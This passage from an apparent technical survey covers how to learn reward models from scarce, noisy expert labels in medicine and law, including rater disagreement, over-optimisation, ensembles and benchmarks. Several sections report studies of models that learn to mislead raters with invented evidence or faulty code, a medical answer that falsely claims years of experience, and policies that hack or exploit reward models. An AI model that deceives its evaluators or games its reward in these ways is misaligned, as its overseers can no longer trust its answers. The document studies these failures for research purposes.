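The chemists were inconsistent, but they also differed from one another in stable ways. Statistical models fitted to one chemist's choices could usually predict that chemist's other choices reasonably well. The models suggested that most chemists relied on only one or two properties, often the arrangement of rings in the molecule, and that their preferences about these properties differed. One favoured certain structures of three fused rings that another avoided. Kutchukian and colleagues argue that these differences need not reflect a lack of expertise, because many starting points can lead to a useful drug and a chemist may sensibly choose one that suits their skills.

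Asking the chemists for their reasons would not have revealed these preferences. On average, they named eight properties they had considered, but these had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted their choices. One chemist didn't mention size, the best predictor of that chemist's selections.

No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell whether physicians disagreed because they were individually inconsistent or because of stable differences between them. But Borgohain and Mariathas could test two other explanations. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. The rate was 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle the question. This is encouraging, since a project can add a missing fact to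 a question but can't resolve an open medical controversy. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and removing the grades of unusually strict or lenient physicians barely changed the total amount of disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

Chandak and colleagues isolated differences of opinion more cleanly by writing dilemmas in which both options were meant to be medically reasonable. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the 25 physicians chose the same option. More labels would measure such a split more precisely but would not show that either side is wrong. The eight physicians who tagged the values at stake rarely contradicted one another directly. Most of their disagreements (83%) were about whether an option affected a value at all.

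### The expertise problem

An expert can also be reliable on one part of a task and unreliable on another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave this difficulty its name and a formal model. They take the reliability parameter described in the previous section, here called β, and let it depend on the pair as well as the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B)))

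Suppose answer A deserves a reward one point higher than answer B. A cardiologist with a β of 2 on questions about heart drugs picks A 88% of the time. On a question about a skin rash, the same cardiologist might have a β of 0.2 and pick A only 55% of the time, barely above chance. The training program receives only the choices, so it has to estimate from them how reliable each expert is on different questions.

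They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four programs acted as raters, comparing short stretches of movement. Each was most reliable in its own region of the task, and its β decreased outside that region. They used PEBBLE, then a leading RLHF method, to learn a reward from these comparisons.

With PEBBLE, the walking figure scored an average of 259 out of 1,000 when a random rater judged each comparison, and 890 when the most reliable rater for each comparison judged it. The pole-balancing score rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is less certain because results varied so much over five runs.

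Some comparisons fell outside every rater's speciality. A hospital would face the same problem when comparing two answers about a patient with both heart failure and a rare skin disease. The researchers tried to avoid such comparisons by choosing pairs of similar movements. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because the reward model learns little from nearly identical movements. When they favoured similar pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, the scores were 939 for walking and 794 for pole-balancing.

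These gains are roughly an upper limit, because the best rater was always known. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that with real people this would have to be estimated. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two ways to estimate it. One fits the reliability value that makes the recorded choices most probable. The other uses only how concentrated a rater's behaviour is, assuming that less competent raters spread their choices more evenly.

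*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the raters' reliability and the correct labels together. For each rater, it keeps a table of how often they answer "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true label. It estimates the true label of every pair from these tables, updates the tables using the estimated labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. A rater who often contradicts reliable raters ends up with less influence.

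The method also gives disputed pairs less weight in DPO training. With its scaling parameter set to 1, a pair on which five equally reliable raters split 3–2 gets a weight of 0.51, and a unanimous pair gets 0.88. No setting gives a unanimous pair more than twice the weight of an evenly split one, so disputed pairs still influence training unless the method classifies them as ties. The researchers report better results than standard methods on general alignment benchmarks.

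In a specialised field, this approach has the drawback that several raters must label the same pairs, which uses up scarce expert time. It also assumes one underlying preference for each pair. Huang and colleagues describe that preference as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct, but the method still counts disagreement with it as a sign of unreliability. If most specialists favour surgery for early prostate cancer, the method will tend to treat those who favour monitoring as unreliable, and may then give their votes less weight on other questions too.

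Reliability estimates can also guide the collection of new labels. Liu and colleagues describe methods that jointly choose the next comparison and the person who will judge it, so that, for example, a difficult question about the heart goes to a cardiologist.

### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose a rater records the wrong answer as better with probability e, at random and whatever the two answers are. If a careful label would favour A with probability p, the recorded label favours A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. A change in p therefore changes the recorded probability by only (1 − 2e) times as much. The information in a label depends on the square of that factor, so for two answers of similar quality, a noisy label carries about

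(1 − 2e)²

of the information in a clean one. That is 0.64 at an error rate of 10% and 0.16 at 30%, so it takes about six labels at 30% error to replace one clean label. The loss is greater for clear-cut pairs. If 90% of careful labels would favour A, an error rate of 10% leaves 0.39 of the information instead of 0.64.

A project with time for three labels at 30% error can spend them on three different pairs or on one. Three pairs give 3 × 0.16, or 0.48 of a clean label. If three raters vote on the same pair, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

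3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The result of the vote is then worth (1 − 0.432)², or 0.32. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises this to 0.37, because a unanimous vote is more reliable, but three separate pairs still carry more information. For training a reward model, it is therefore usually better to label new pairs than to relabel old ones. Repeated labels make more sense in a test set, where a wrong label counts against a model that was right. A project also needs some pairs labelled by more than one rater to estimate its error rate.

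That estimate follows from raw agreement. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Doubling that probability and subtracting one gives (1 − 2e)², the value of each label relative to a clean one. The 84.1% agreement in the German study would mean an error rate of about 9%, with each label worth 0.68 of a clean one. HealthBench's 77.5% would mean an error rate of about 13%, with each label worth 0.55.

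These conversions count every disagreement as a mistake, so they overstate the error rate where experts hold different but defensible views. They also assume that raters make mistakes independently. When raters share a mistake, they agree, and the calculation counts their wrong labels as correct.

### Convincing wrong answers

Adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough to fool 80% of raters, a majority of three will choose it about 90% of the time, and a larger panel will choose it even more often. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, members of the public made this kind of mistake when they found inaccurate medical answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers.

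RLHF can make convincing wrong answers more common, because it rewards whatever raters approve of. Wen and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of running.

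The models in that experiment are now old, and specialists with more time would presumably catch more of the errors. But Geng and colleagues describe a medical answer from a much newer model that shows how the same pressure could work. A man had asked about his wife's prenatal test results after an earlier pregnancy ended because of a severe malformation. The answer interpreted the results correctly and with great sympathy, but claimed more than 15 years' experience of reviewing such reports. The researchers argue that raters making an overall choice might well have preferred it because it sounded authoritative. The answer fails ProMedical's safety rules because the claim is false. This is a single example, and the researchers did not measure how often such claims mislead raters.

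Experts sometimes recognise that they can't judge an answer. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the necessary expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. A form that requires a choice between A and B would turn those abstentions into guesses. If 14% of labels are random guesses and the rest are clean, the overall error rate is 7%, and 100 labels carry about as much information as 74 clean ones. Discarding the guesses leaves 86 clean labels, so letting experts abstain preserves information as well as saving time. It doesn't help when an answer is wrong but persuasive, because a rater who is convinced by it sees no reason to abstain.

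## What happens when a reward model has few comparisons

A reward model fitted to a few hundred expert comparisons may rank every one of those pairs correctly and still score new answers inaccurately. Training the policy makes this worse because it favours the answers with the highest scores, some of which are high only because the reward model is wrong.

### Answers that the data does not cover

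Preference data covers an answer if the labelled pairs include enough similar answers to make its score reliable. Suppose a reward model scores answers with a weighted sum of features, one of which records whether an answer mentions kidney function. If no answer in a hospital's 500 pairs mentions it, the pairs carry no information about that feature's weight. The score of an answer that does mention kidney function then depends partly on the weight's initial value.

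A language model's general knowledge can fill some of these gaps. But Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that turning a language model into a reward model can distort what it learned earlier and make it less reliable on answers unlike its training data.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an upper limit on the error of the fitted weights in the weighted-sum model. Ignoring constants, the limit grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 500 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 2.9, and reducing it to 0.29 takes about 50,000 comparisons. The limit applies only to combinations of features that the data covers. It is lower for models with few features, such as those in a later section,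 which includes a learning curve from Novartis.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of all the sizes they tested did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times instead of once did not. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, although the researchers mention that other internal results contradicted this. Franzone and colleagues' legal reward models improved with fewer than 2,000 comparisons, so that figure isn't a universal minimum.

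### Shortcuts that fit the labels

Even where the data covers a question, several explanations may fit the labels equally well. A feature unrelated to quality has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels on all ten pairs in a dataset, so among 4,096 such features, about four would match by luck. If there are more features than pairs, some weighted sum of them can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. A perfect fit to a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has learned what the experts care about.

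More labels remove coincidences like these, but not shortcuts that correlate with quality in the data. Thorough answers tend to be longer, and specialists often write confidently and organise their points under headings. A reward model that relies on length, tone or format can therefore do well on new pairs from the same source, as length did in the legal pairs described earlier. Gao and colleagues point out that such a shortcut fails once training pushes the policy beyond the range in which extra length was a sign of quality. In other experiments, they saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

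DPO and similar methods have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on response length. Correcting for length during training did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut isn't enough to prevent the problem.

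Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show which shortcut a reward model has learned. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same preference data. They started from five language models that differed only in their pretraining random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. On a helpfulness dataset, the 770-million-parameter versions averaged 68.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The training set had about 22,000 examples, far more than most specialised projects can collect.

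### High scores with little evidence behind them

The reward model must be accurate on the answers the policy ends up choosing, which is a stricter requirement than being accurate on average. Zhu and colleagues proved that the usual way of fitting a reward can fail this requirement. In their example with four possible answers, a policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward gets at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best answer would, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic policy, which marks down answers with little data behind them, has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

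In a simpler example, the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. Raters compare A with B a thousand times but C with B only once. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the best fit gives C the highest score allowed, and the policy chooses C, which loses 2 points of true reward compared with choosing A. The average loss is about 0.54, and another thousand comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

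Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method finds every set of weights reasonably compatible with the comparisons, then scores each policy using the set that gives it the lowest reward. This amounts to subtracting a safety margin from the estimated reward, with a wider margin where data is scarce. For example, if C has an estimate of 3 and a margin of 5, and A has an estimate of 1 and a margin of 0.2, then C counts as −2 and A as 0.8, so the policy chooses A.

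The pessimistic policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data covers well. But if the best treatment doesn't appear in the comparisons, the pessimistic policy would miss it and may fall far short of a policy that recommends it.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that with unlimited comparisons, the ordinary estimate converges to the true reward and the policy's loss falls to zero. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because convergence requires every answer to keep appearing in new comparisons. That condition is hard to meet in a specialised field, where a hospital can double its dataset and still have only one comparison about a rare disease.

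### True quality rises and then falls

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers, which would be very expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues instead simulated the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, which are the proxy reward.

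As optimisation went on, the true reward first rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that these formulas fitted the true reward well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain would fall to zero.

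Gao and colleagues explain the curve by two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy reward. Training selects answers with high scores, so it partly selects answers that scored too high by chance. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any rise in score reflects better answers. But true quality still rises, so noise can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind of error, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those in the training data and the link between score and quality weakens.

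"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) found that training the reward model on more data reduced over-optimisation, but found no simple rule for how much. A larger policy didn't make over-optimisation worse in its tests. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

### How much improvement the data allows

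Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a rule from a simplified model and tested it. They imagine a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any new prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The starting policy picks a suitable response without knowing its reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use M comparisons between pairs from the stock, but whoever picked the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt. The trained policy's expected gain over μ, written Δ, then satisfies

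Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence allowed between the trained policy and the starting one, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A larger probability p means that more of the responses compared for one prompt also suit a new prompt, so p reflects how useful those comparisons are for other prompts.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ.

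The data limit depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM at most suit the new prompt. The comparisons give no information about the remaining responses, so picking one earns μ on average. At best, the policy picks the best suitable response among those compared. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, so the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response. The bound holds even if the policy has access to the exact reward of every compared response, so wrong labels don't change it.

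Suppose p is 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration. The last column converts the KL limit into the number of answers in best-of-N.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL at which data becomes the limit | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats | 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | 5,400 |

A hundred times as many comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 58%. Letting the policy move beyond the KL values in the table can't raise the maximum, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. If p were 0.001, perhaps because the comparisons cover drug interactions and the new questions are about surgery, 1,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 1.5σ. Getting back to 2.5σ would take 10,000 comparisons.

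These are generous upper bounds. A gain of 2.5σ would put the average answer above about 99% of the starting policy's answers, and few projects should expect that from 1,000 comparisons. The researchers also proved that comparing every pair within a small set of responses and choosing the highest-ranked one can achieve gains of the same general order, but the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which at p = 0.01 means 80,000 comparisons.

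The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true rewards. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset and formed 300 pairs of answers to each. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they varied N in best-of-N and recorded the highest true reward each proxy achieved. They also reweighted the answers by the exponential of their scores, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

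They then checked how closely the peak gains followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gains that the curve explains. For the noisy labels, the 70-billion-parameter model chose each label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-N | Reweighting |
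|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, with R² of 0.571 and 0.803 for the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-N. The results distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For the same proxy, log M reached an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). With either formula, each doubling of the data adds a small and roughly similar improvement.

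The experiment used simulated preferences and general prompts, so nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for experts. The true rewards weren't quite normally distributed, and the researchers didn't train any policies. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600, covered only two prompts, whereas a hospital would probably spread that many over hundreds of questions. The researchers also located each peak using the true reward, which a real project can't observe without asking more experts.

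### KL limits and early stopping

The simplest defence is to keep the policy close to where it started. Work by Aouad and colleagues suggests setting the KL budget at about log(pM), so that less data means a tighter limit. This is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real field.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a drug warning and flattery are equally unlikely under the starting policy, adding either incurs the same penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that a KL penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and that the policy ought to move when the evidence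 for an improvement is strong.

Early stopping requires noticing when true quality begins to fall, and detecting this in a specialised field takes more expert labels. Suppose specialists compare the policy's answers with the starting model's at two points in training, using 400 pairs each time. The difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a real fall of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Those 800 comparisons would take 400 hours at the 30 minutes per pair that ProMedical's physicians needed.

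Staying close to the starting policy can also increase reward hacking later in training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first learned from a fixed dataset and then continued training on answers they generated themselves. More conservative training in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another defence is to train several reward models and be wary when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

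mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case = min(r₁, …, r_k)

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · variance

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.4. B has the higher mean, 2.3 to 2.0, because one model rates it very highly. A has the higher worst-case score, 1.9 to 1.4, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score, about 2.0 to 1.6 with λ at 0.5. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring are practical forms of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that the reward model should output a probability distribution over rewards, from which a single principle yields the pessimistic score.

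Taking the minimum score across reward models makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues used the same simulated set-up as Gao and colleagues, but with an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules for combining the models' scores showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

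Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. This is good evidence for using ensembles and KL penalties together. However, each reward model was trained on about 46,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well an ensemble works with a few hundred.

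Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ensembles performed better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but policies still learned to exploit the whole ensemble. The policies produced summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality, and they overused stock answer formats when rewarded for helpfulness. Few hospitals or law firms can pretrain several language models, though they could start from publicly available models made by different developers.

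### Why a shared error goes unnoticed

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members disagree about it. Suppose reward model j gives an answer the score

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the members share and u_j is an error of its own. The difference between two members' scores is u_j − u_k, so the shared error cancels out. Averaging J members gives q + c plus the average of their individual errors. More members shrink that last part but leave c untouched.

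Suppose a hospital trains five reward models on the same 500 pairs, in which the better answer usually sounds more confident. A new answer sounds confident but leaves out the interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic. Its true reward is 0, but all five models give it 3. The mean and minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero, so every rule in the previous section also gives the answer a reward of 3.

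Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no calculation using the scores alone can separate an answer's true quality from the error the evaluators share. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. To tell the two apart, a project needs outside evidence, such as an expert's judgement or a check against a known correct answer.

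The same work gives a formula for the effective number of independent reward models in an ensemble. If the errors of its J members have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, this number is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the effective number stays below 2 however many members are added.

In a small audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

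The other test used school mathematics problems, where an answer checker determines whether each answer is correct. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the one with the highest average score from five reward models was selected. The selected answer was correct for 10% of the test problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. Single reward models did almost 3 percentage points worse on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including the worst-case rule, clearly beat the average. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so this was an unusually hard setting for any reward model.

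Even when an ensemble helps at first, the policy can learn to exploit the errors its members share as training continues. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned from the combined judgements of several language models on similar mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved for a while. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with one judge.

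### Fresh labels on the policy's new answers

Labelling the policy's current answers addresses the coverage problem directly. After a round of training, experts compare answers from the new policy, developers refit the reward model, and training resumes. If the policy has learned to sound confident while omitting warnings, the experts see those answers and can rank them lower. The uncertainty estimates behind pessimistic scores can also help developers choose which answers to label, as a later section explains.

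Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels over several rounds. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same total movement d over k rounds adds βd · log k to the true reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Because the gain is proportional to β, fresh labels help with the errors that make quality fall, but not with the random noise that makes part of every score increase illusory.

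*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with simulated labels. In each round, a large reward model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. With labels from the first round only, the true reward eventually fell below zero when the policy moved too far, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

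Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage came from having more data, since the final reward model trained on four times as many labels as the first. But refitting the reward model on only the latest labels, without increasing their number, also prevented the collapse. So it matters whether the labels describe the policy's current answers, as well as how many there are.

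Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. A team that notices reward hacking should therefore probably restart training as well as correct the reward.

Four rounds of 1,000 labels would take 2,000 hours at the ProMedical pace, and the experts would have to be available again after each round. A project with only 1,000 labels in total could split them into four rounds of 250, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this. The first reward model might then be too inaccurate to improve the policy, and the experts would spend the next round comparing bad answers.

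## Adapting general reward models to a specialised field

A project with 1,000 expert labels can supplement them with general preference data, which is plentiful, or start from one of the many published reward models trained on such data. A strong language model can also act as an LLM judge with no preference training. A hospital or law firm could use either kind of model as it stands, or adapt it with whatever expert data it has.

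### How general models score in law

LegalRewardBench, by Huang and colleagues and introduced in the first section, measures how well this works for Chinese law. Its 1,331 pairs cover five levels of skill: knowing the law, understanding documents, analysing cases, reaching decisions and drafting. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote scoring criteria for each task, and a program or a language model scored the answers against them. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, and five master's students in law checked the pairs. Checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair the researchers kept.

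A pair was kept only if the student agreed with the automatic scores. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time. Agreement was 96% on drafting tasks, but the students could read the automatic scorer's reasons for those tasks, which may have pushed them towards the same choice.

For some of the tested models, the table shows the percentage of pairs on which the model chose the preferred answer. Scalar reward models are the kind described so far.

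| Model | Used as | Overall | Knowledge | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | LLM judge | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | LLM judge | 83.7 | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.1 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 75.7 | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne-8B, a legal language model | LLM judge | 74.7 | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 70.9 | 68.3 | 63.7 |
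| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM judge | 67.4 | 68.3 | 65.3 |

The best judge matches the labels about as often as the annotators match each other, so this test can't measure much further improvement. LegalOne-8B has more legal knowledge than Qwen3-8B but is much worse at comparing drafts, and Huang and colleagues conclude that solving legal tasks and judging legal answers may be separate skills.

Their view that general preferences transfer poorly to law rests on comparing ready-made reward models with LLM judges that are mostly far larger. When the base model was the same, general preference training raised accuracy from 75.7% to 78.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 67.4% to 70.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.2% to 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. So general preferences seem to help in law, though not enough to make a small model as good as a large judge. Length may account for some of the gain, since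 the preferred answers were a third longer on average than the rejected ones.

Model size only partly explains how well a reward model judges specialised text. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of long research reports about subjects such as finance and technology, with the reports in each pair differing in length by at most 10%. A scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters chose the better report 66% of the time, no more often than one with 8 billion. Large LLM judges chose correctly between 75% and 92% of the time. The researchers suggest that LLM judges do better because they can reason in detail about a report before choosing. That evidently requires a capable model, since the only small LLM judge tested, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than chance.

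Huang and colleagues also tested whether models that are more accurate on their pairs pick better answers. Ten models each picked the best of four answers that Qwen3-4B had written to questions from two other legal benchmarks. The answers averaged 51.0 without selection. Claude Opus 4.5 raised this to 54.3 and the newer Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B raised it to 52.4, while an older Skywork model, with 67% accuracy on the pairs, lowered it to 50.9. The ten models ranked in almost the same order on both tests. But the gains were small, and picking the best of four answers puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

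Showing the judge a reference answer helped more than most changes to the model. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.8%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, about the level of the best judge without references. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators based their scoring criteria on the same reference answers. References helped less with drafting, where a good document can take many forms, and two of the five judges became less accurate. A law firm can use this method only for questions that somebody has already answered well.

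### Medical images are harder to judge

Models that judge medical answers often have to interpret a scan as well as text. In *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three general practitioners compared pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about medical images and chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. The researchers had selected difficult questions, which at least three of five small models failed to answer.

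OpenAI's o1, the best of 32 models, agreed with the physicians 69% of the time. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, reached 65%, and five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%. Guessing would give about 50%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones presumably do better.

The gap between these scores and the legal ones doesn't show that medicine is harder to judge than law. Ding and colleagues drew the two answers at random from a pool written by twelve models, so many pairs may have been nearly tied, whereas the legal pairs had to differ clearly in score. It's also unclear how consistent the physicians were. The researchers report that at least two of the three agreed on every answer they checked, but this is always true when three people choose between two options. They also report that all three agreed on most dimensions.

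Ding and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on 10,000 other difficult questions. Training it to imitate responses from the 72-billion-parameter version raised the smaller model's agreement with the physicians from 52.2% to 57.5%, while DPO raised it to 54.9%. Neither method used expert labels. The larger model agreed with the physicians only 65% of the time, which limited what the smaller one could learn from it.

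Training on more carefully constructed medical data has worked better, at least on text. Geng and colleagues trained reward models on ProMedical's largely machine-labelled pairs, and these models reached 85% to 87% accuracy on ProMedical's physician-labelled test set. Existing small medical reward models did reasonably well on general usefulness but poorly on safety. However, ProMedical's training and test labels follow the same kind of criteria, so these figures may overstate how well the models would do at another hospital.

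### Training on 39,000 legal pairs

A field-specific dataset doesn't always improve a reward model. Huang and colleagues assembled about 39,000 preference pairs, 33,000 of them from judicial exam questions. For each question, two language models wrote a total of six answers, GPT-5.2 scored them against a reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

They trained two kinds of reward model on these pairs. The scalar version is an ordinary reward model that ends in a scoring layer. The generative version keeps the language model's original last layer, writes a comparison of the two answers and ends with a verdict. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark.

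| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no training | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| LLM judge shown a reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |

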